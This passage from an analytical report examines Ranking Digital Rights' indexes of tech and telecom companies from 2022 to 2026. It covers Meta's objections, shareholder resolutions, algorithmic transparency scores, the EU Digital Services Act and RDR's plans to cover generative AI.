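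A high score would have the opposite weakness, since a company can publish a policy and not follow it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Congress in October 2020 that the company had stopped recommending groups devoted to politics or social issues. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, later found that it was still recommending them. The review process may even encourage companies to focus on what they publish. Seeing the preliminary results lets companies identify policies they can easily disclose or improve, according to a description of the project published by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. Lokot and Wijermars observe that RDR acts as a "coach" as well as a "referee," advising companies on how to do better in its own ranking, though they do not discuss the gap between disclosure and conduct. If the advice is to publish something, a company can follow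 it without changing how it treats its users.

RDR's answer is that accountability begins with disclosure. Dheere, writing as RDR's director in *The decision only we can make*, said that it uses companies' statements as "a baseline against which to measure their practice." The Facebook case supports this. Reporters could show that Facebook had broken its word because Zuckerberg had said something definite, which would be much harder to do with a company that promises nothing. But RDR establishes only the baseline. Somebody else has to measure the practice, and companies can make that difficult. In October 2020, for example, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that collects data on how advertisers target people on the platform.

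RDR recognized that outsiders need more than companies' written policies. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2022) recommended that companies give independent researchers and regulators access to advertising data, partly so that they could check whether companies enforce their rules as they claim. This access would do more to help outsiders check what companies do than another indicator on disclosure.

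### Meta's objections

In July 2022 the digital rights organization Access Now wrote to all 14 platforms and asked each to make one improvement based on RDR's findings. Six had replied by early September, and only Meta challenged RDR's standards, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now Ranking Digital Rights ask for improvements*.

Meta's best argument was that RDR gave companies no credit for disclosing what an assessment had found or what they had done about it. RDR largely conceded this in *Meta Can Do Better, If They Try* (2022), agreeing that its indicators on impact assessment "focus on procedural transparency" rather than on publishing results. The indicators do fall short of the UNGPs here, but correcting them would have done little to raise Meta's scores on algorithms and advertising, because the assessments it had published were about particular countries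 and its plans to expand encryption. Human rights groups had also complained that Meta shared very little from its assessment of India, which was meant to examine its role in spreading hate speech and incitement to violence there.

Meta also thought it deserved more credit for its commitment to human rights in developing AI. In its policy, Meta stated that human rights "guide" this work and that it recognized the importance of the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. RDR gave Meta partial credit for an implied commitment and asked for an explicit one, much as it had with Google and Microsoft in the pilot.

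Meta's complaint that the standards were unattainable is harder to settle. RDR replied that no company had published data on enforcing its content rules in 2015, but by 2022 companies that didn't were becoming the exception. Microsoft also met every element of the impact assessment indicator on government policies. On algorithms, however, the best platform had earned less than a quarter of the points. The low scores may reflect unwillingness more than difficulty, because much of what RDR asks for is a description of work that a careful company would already be doing.

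### Shareholder proposals

A low score gives investors something specific to ask for, even if it does not prove misconduct. In 2021, investors with nearly $6 trillion in assets signed a statement urging the ranked companies to make improvements that RDR had identified. By May 2022 the signatories held $9 trillion. That spring RDR directly supported shareholder resolutions for the first time, at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both resolutions called on the company to assess the human rights impact of its targeted advertising, which RDR also looks for in G4c. Investors cited RDR's standards in resolutions at Apple and Twitter as well, and RDR later wrote that proposals had cited its data increasingly often since 2020.

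Support from most investors may not be enough to pass such a resolution. Ranking Digital Rights noted that five of the 14 platforms (Alphabet, Baidu, Meta, VK and Yandex) had more than one class of shares. This can give founders and other insiders far more votes than their stake in the company would suggest. Suppose insiders own 15 percent of a company's shares, and their shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one. The insiders then have 150 votes for every 85 held by everyone else, so a proposal that they oppose and all other shareholders support receives only 36 percent of the vote. The published result at such a company can greatly understate support among outside investors.

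Abrougui and colleagues wrote that the wider campaign for impact assessments and transparency reports had helped bring about new commitments from Microsoft and substantial shareholder support at Apple. RDR belonged to the movement it was judging. In September 2022, RDR wrote that Meta's shareholders had strongly supported calls to assess the harms of its advertising model, but that Zuckerberg's voting power had blocked them. Meta still did not report on the global human rights effects of its ad targeting and published no data on how it enforced its advertising rules.

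## Platforms, telecoms and generative AI, 2023 to 2026

RDR published its next ranking of the platforms, the 2025 Big Tech Edition, on April 28, 2025, three years after the Big Tech Scorecard. The new edition covered 14 companies and 43 of their services and used the same indicators as in 2022. RDR considered only policies in force on August 1, 2024. ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, entered the index for the first time, and Yahoo left it.

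No company scored above 50 percent in the 2025 RDR Index. Microsoft came first with 50, the same score as in 2022, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). Ranking Digital Rights' *Google, LLC* puts Google second with 49 percent, followed by Meta with 47. Amazon and VK, a Russian social media company, shared last place with 27. Twitter, now called X, fell from first place to seventh.

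Microsoft's published score did not change, but the company probably improved a little. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) compares the 13 companies in both editions, using only the questions asked both times and correcting a few of the 2022 scores. It reports gains at ten companies and declines only at X, VK and Apple, so Microsoft must have been among the ten. The press release mentions only two declines, perhaps because Apple lost just 0.27 points.

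### Algorithm results in 2025

As in 2020 and 2022, fewer than half the companies disclosed that they carry out human rights impact assessments of their algorithms. ByteDance had replaced Yahoo in the group. Yahoo, then part of Verizon Media, was one of the four platforms with some assessment in 2020, while ByteDance gave no sign of assessing its algorithms specifically.

Ndiwalana reported that Meta had become somewhat more open about assessing the risks its algorithms pose to freedom of expression, and that Alphabet and Tencent had become slightly more open about assessing the risk of discrimination. In 2019, Microsoft had been one of the first companies to earn credit for assessing AI, but in 2025 RDR found no disclosure from it about assessing the risk of discrimination.

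Samsung was the only company with an explicit, clear commitment to human rights in developing and using algorithms. Alibaba's and Alphabet's commitments were limited and often unclear. However, Samsung offered little evidence of acting on its commitment. Ranking Digital Rights' *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* notes that Samsung based its AI ethics principles on international human rights standards but disclosed neither due diligence on its algorithms nor operating policies for them.

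RDR groups its indicators on algorithmic transparency into a separate score, which averaged 21 percent. Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*, a summary in an online library on sustainable finance, gives the scores of the two best companies and the four worst. Those scores and the overall average imply that the other eight companies averaged about 23 or 24 percent.

| Company | Total score | Algorithmic transparency | What RDR found on algorithms |
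|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 43% | 38% | A full explanation of TikTok's recommendations, but no policy on developing algorithms |
| Alibaba | 33% | 36% | An outline of how its main algorithms work, but no assessment of their human rights risks |
| Apple | 44% | 8% | Some user control over data used to train its assistant, Siri |
| Tencent | 30% | 8% | Slightly more than before on assessing discrimination |
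| Samsung | 28% | 8% | An explicit human rights commitment, but no operating policies |
| Amazon | 27% | 8% | Some user control over data used to train its assistant, Alexa |

ByteDance and Alibaba did well mainly because they explained how their systems work. TikTok described more fully than any other service what its recommendations depend on. But *ByteDance Ltd*, by Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), reports that TikTok claimed to conduct human rights impact assessments without indicating whether they covered algorithms, and RDR found no assessment of algorithms at Alibaba.

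A company could be open about its algorithms and still give users little control over them. Alibaba's AliGenie had the best algorithmic transparency of the four virtual assistants in the index, while Alexa and Siri tied for last, but AliGenie used people's data to develop algorithms without letting them opt out. Only Amazon and Apple let users of their assistants control this use of their data. RDR therefore overstated the finding when it said in a press release that companies were training AI on users' data "with no way for users to opt out." Most social media companies did not disclose whether they offered a choice.

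No company earned more than half the available points on targeted advertising, for the third time in a row. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) found that only Alphabet disclosed any assessment of its effects, a civil rights audit that included content moderation on the company's advertising platforms. It was unclear whether the audit was part of a regular process. Some of Meta's disclosures were out of date because they came from the 2020 civil rights audit. TikTok was the only platform that clearly barred advertisers from targeting specific individuals. None of the four platforms in RDR's pilot had prohibited this.

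### Chinese regulators and foreign investors

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu improved more than any other companies. Their governance scores rose by 21, nearly 15 and 11 points respectively, according to *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency* (Zhang, 2025). Alibaba and Tencent made human rights commitments for the first time, and Baidu disclosed that it works with outside human rights experts on company-wide due diligence. RDR's executive summary credits all three with assessing how government rules affect both freedom of expression and privacy, but its page on Alibaba describes only privacy assessments.

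China also provides the clearest link between a law and a disclosure about algorithms. A 2022 regulation requires companies to file basic information with the government about recommendation algorithms that could strongly influence public opinion. Alibaba then explained to users, for the first time, the core principles behind its main algorithms, including those on AliGenie and the shopping site Taobao. This explanation was probably compliance too, because Article 16 of the regulation requires companies to publish the basic principles and main workings of their recommendation services. Ranking Digital Rights' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited* nevertheless says that the company "went beyond compliance" by telling users as well as the government.

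The regulation cannot be the whole cause, because Tencent is also subject to it and scored only 8 percent on algorithmic transparency. Alibaba had unusually strong reasons to please the authorities. It had faced intense scrutiny since late 2020, including a large antitrust fine, and the market regulator did not confirm until August 2024 that the company had completed its "rectification."

Zhang also emphasized pressure from foreign investors. By August 2023 China's big technology companies had lost more than $1 trillion in market value. In 2022 Sustainalytics, the firm that had helped RDR test its first draft, downgraded Tencent and Baidu over their role in internet censorship. Investors who consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) records then sold more than $1 billion of Tencent shares. Many of the new disclosures appeared in the companies' ESG reports.

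This explanation is plausible, but it relies largely on timing, and regulators and investors were pressing the companies in the same years. It also explains the governance scores better than the gaps in the companies' disclosures. Investors had worried about the companies' role in censorship, yet all three disclosed little about government demands to restrict content or hand over user data. Investor pressure seems to have worked mainly where the Chinese government had little reason to object.

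### X under a new owner

On the same questions as in its previous assessment, X lost 14.62 points, the largest fall in the history of the index. RDR had last assessed the company just before Elon Musk bought it in 2022. After the sale, X became a private company and eliminated its human rights team. It stopped disclosing who oversees human rights or how it consults outside groups, and it published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023. It also removed many of the reports that Twitter had published since 2011.

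The cut-off date made X's fall look somewhat worse, because the company published a new transparency report in September 2024, a month too late to earn credit. X also remained comparatively open in other areas, and Altiorem lists it first for both data handling and "user agency," which concerns the choices users have. However, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (August 2025) found no evidence that X had committed to responsible AI.

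Private ownership explains part of X's decline, since the law requires less disclosure from private companies than from listed ones. ByteDance, also private, scored 11 percent on governance, and only X scored lower. But ByteDance published data on the content and accounts TikTok restricts, and TikTok had the highest freedom of expression score of any company. X could have published the same kind of data as a private company, so the choices of its new owner and managers better explain the missing reports.

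### How much did the ranking matter?

The contrast between Alibaba and X suggests that the ranking has limited influence on its own. Between 2022 and 2025, Alibaba's score rose from 26 to 33 percent, Microsoft's and Meta's barely changed, and X's fell sharply, although X had led the previous ranking. RDR asked all the companies the same questions and publicized all their results, so pressure from the ranking alone cannot explain why their scores moved in different directions.

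The ranking may affect what a company publishes once the company has some other reason to publish more. Alibaba and Baidu gave RDR feedback for the first time in 2025, after several years of growing pressure from regulators and investors. They could have used RDR's indicators as a list of what to disclose, although RDR has not shown that they did.

Two days after publication, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2025) reported that investors were dismayed by the companies' lack of progress. However, insiders at companies such as Meta and Alphabet can still outvote these investors.

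### The EU duty to assess systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, could do more than the ranking to make companies disclose how they assess their algorithms. Article 34 requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including how algorithms contribute to them. Facebook is designated as such a platform under Article 33, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Ndiwalana attributed the risk assessment duty to the EU AI Act, but RDR's page on ByteDance correctly names the DSA.

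The rules took effect in August 2023 for 19 services named by the EU, according to The Star's *Microsoft's Bing, LinkedIn vows more ads transparency* (2023). These included Facebook, LinkedIn and Bing. The law also requires platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. RDR nonetheless found that TikTok offered no way to opt out of its recommendations, a finding that probably reflects TikTok's policies for users outside Europe.

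In November 2024 the EU released risk assessment reports from very large platforms, including TikTok. RDR's cut-off for the 2025 edition was three months earlier, so none of these reports counted. The finding that fewer than half the companies disclosed assessments of their algorithms therefore predates their release. Google (2025) has since produced another report, which assesses services such as YouTube and Google Shopping separately.

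Scores on G4d could rise sharply in the next platform edition, even if companies do only what the DSA requires. In 2019 RDR accepted assessments whatever a company called them, and the assessments required by Article 34 cover risks to fundamental rights. The credit companies earn may depend on whether RDR accepts an assessment that covers only the EU. The law will have little effect on companies such as Baidu and Kakao, whose main services operate mostly in their home countries.

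### Telecom companies in 2026

RDR ranked telecom companies again in June 2026, scoring 12 of them on policies in force on August 31, 2025. Telefónica came first for the fourth time in a row, with 57 percent, followed by MTN of South Africa and América Móvil. Ooredoo came last with 14 percent. The average score rose from 29 percent in 2022 to 34 percent.

For the first time, all 12 companies disclosed some form of human rights impact or risk assessment, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026). In 2019, eight telecom companies showed no sign of assessing any human rights risks. RDR suggested that the change may have been encouraged by the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which requires companies to report on their social and environmental effects. Companies outside Europe also treat the directive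 as a benchmark, and it emphasizes board oversight and risk management, where RDR saw the most progress. But governments loosened its requirements in early 2026, so any effect may not last.

Six of the 12 telecom companies disclosed that they assess the human rights risks of AI or other algorithmic systems, a slightly larger share than among the platforms. Some of this evidence is weak. Ucciferri's *Signal vs. noise* gives two examples of improvement. América Móvil promised to carry out data protection assessments when it uses AI to process data. The Emirati company e& wrote that its AI development must follow current privacy rules, which only commits it to obeying the law. Ucciferri called such examples "isolated and non-committal."

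The average score for algorithmic transparency was only 15 percent, based on 36 elements from ten indicators. Half the companies explicitly committed to human rights in developing and using algorithms: América Móvil, Deutsche Telekom, MTN, Telefónica, Telenor and Vodafone. AT&T, Axiata of Malaysia, e& and Orange published ethical principles without grounding them in human rights. RDR's executive summary lists Ooredoo among the companies with new AI principles, but Ucciferri's account for RDR leaves it out of that group.

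Most of these principles were high-level and non-binding, and few companies explained how they put them into practice. Ranking Digital Rights found detailed procedures for monitoring and managing AI only at Telefónica and Telenor. Deutsche Telekom had a policy for its engineers that set out safeguards before design, during development and after launch. AT&T mentioned a similar internal document but did not publish it.

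Bharti Airtel had no AI principles, but it was the only one of the 12 companies that clearly told customers it uses their data to develop algorithms. None disclosed whether customers could opt out.

Low scores extended beyond these 12 companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social and environmental performance, covered 75 telecom companies in its 2026 Digital Inclusion Benchmark. They averaged 13 percent on AI governance, and two thirds scored zero. RDR contributed to that research, so the two results are not fully independent.

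More telecom companies were disclosing assessments, but some had given up outside review of their work. Vodafone and MTN left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2024 and 2025. Telefónica had left in 2022 and later ended a partnership on impact assessments with BSR, a consulting firm, after which it disclosed less about the scope of its due diligence. Ranking Digital Rights (2026) noted that leaving the GNI weakened Vodafone's disclosure of how it assesses government laws and regulations.

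### RDR's new homes and generative AI

RDR changed host institutions twice during this period. It began at New America, a US think tank, and moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance on January 1, 2024, according to the alliance's *Transition of Ranking Digital Rights from New America*. The move led RDR to drop Yahoo from its ranking because the company, which belongs to a private equity firm, did not fit the alliance's selection criteria. Yahoo had scored highest on algorithmic transparency in 2022, so RDR lost one of its more useful comparisons.

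In 2026, before publishing the telecom edition, RDR became an independent initiative. Its fiscal sponsor, the nonprofit Superbloom Design, provides a legal and financial home. In *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, the group announced a new program on the transparency, power and partnerships of companies that provide generative AI. RDR also plans short investigations of other industries, such as gaming and surveillance, that will go beyond privacy and freedom of expression.

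RDR did not score OpenAI or Anthropic in any index through June 2026. Several companies it ranked, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, develop generative AI, but the virtual assistants it assessed in 2025 were AliGenie, Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. The 2026 research mentions OpenAI only for its dealings with telecom companies. For example, e& experimented with ChatGPT for customer service, and Deutsche Telekom signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI.

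*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, already scores OpenAI, as one of 13 developers of the large models behind generative AI. Like RDR, it uses a list of indicators to score what companies disclose, but the two indexes cover different topics. Stanford's indicators include a model's size and architecture, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon received no points for basic information of this kind.

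Alibaba ranked second in RDR's algorithmic transparency scores but in the bottom half of Stanford's index. It had told shoppers how its recommendations work, which reveals little about how it builds its language models. Some of RDR's existing standards would suit a developer such as OpenAI, including those on impact assessments and on users' control over training data. F12, the standard on how a platform ranks or recommends content, would need substantial changes to cover a chatbot that writes its own answers.
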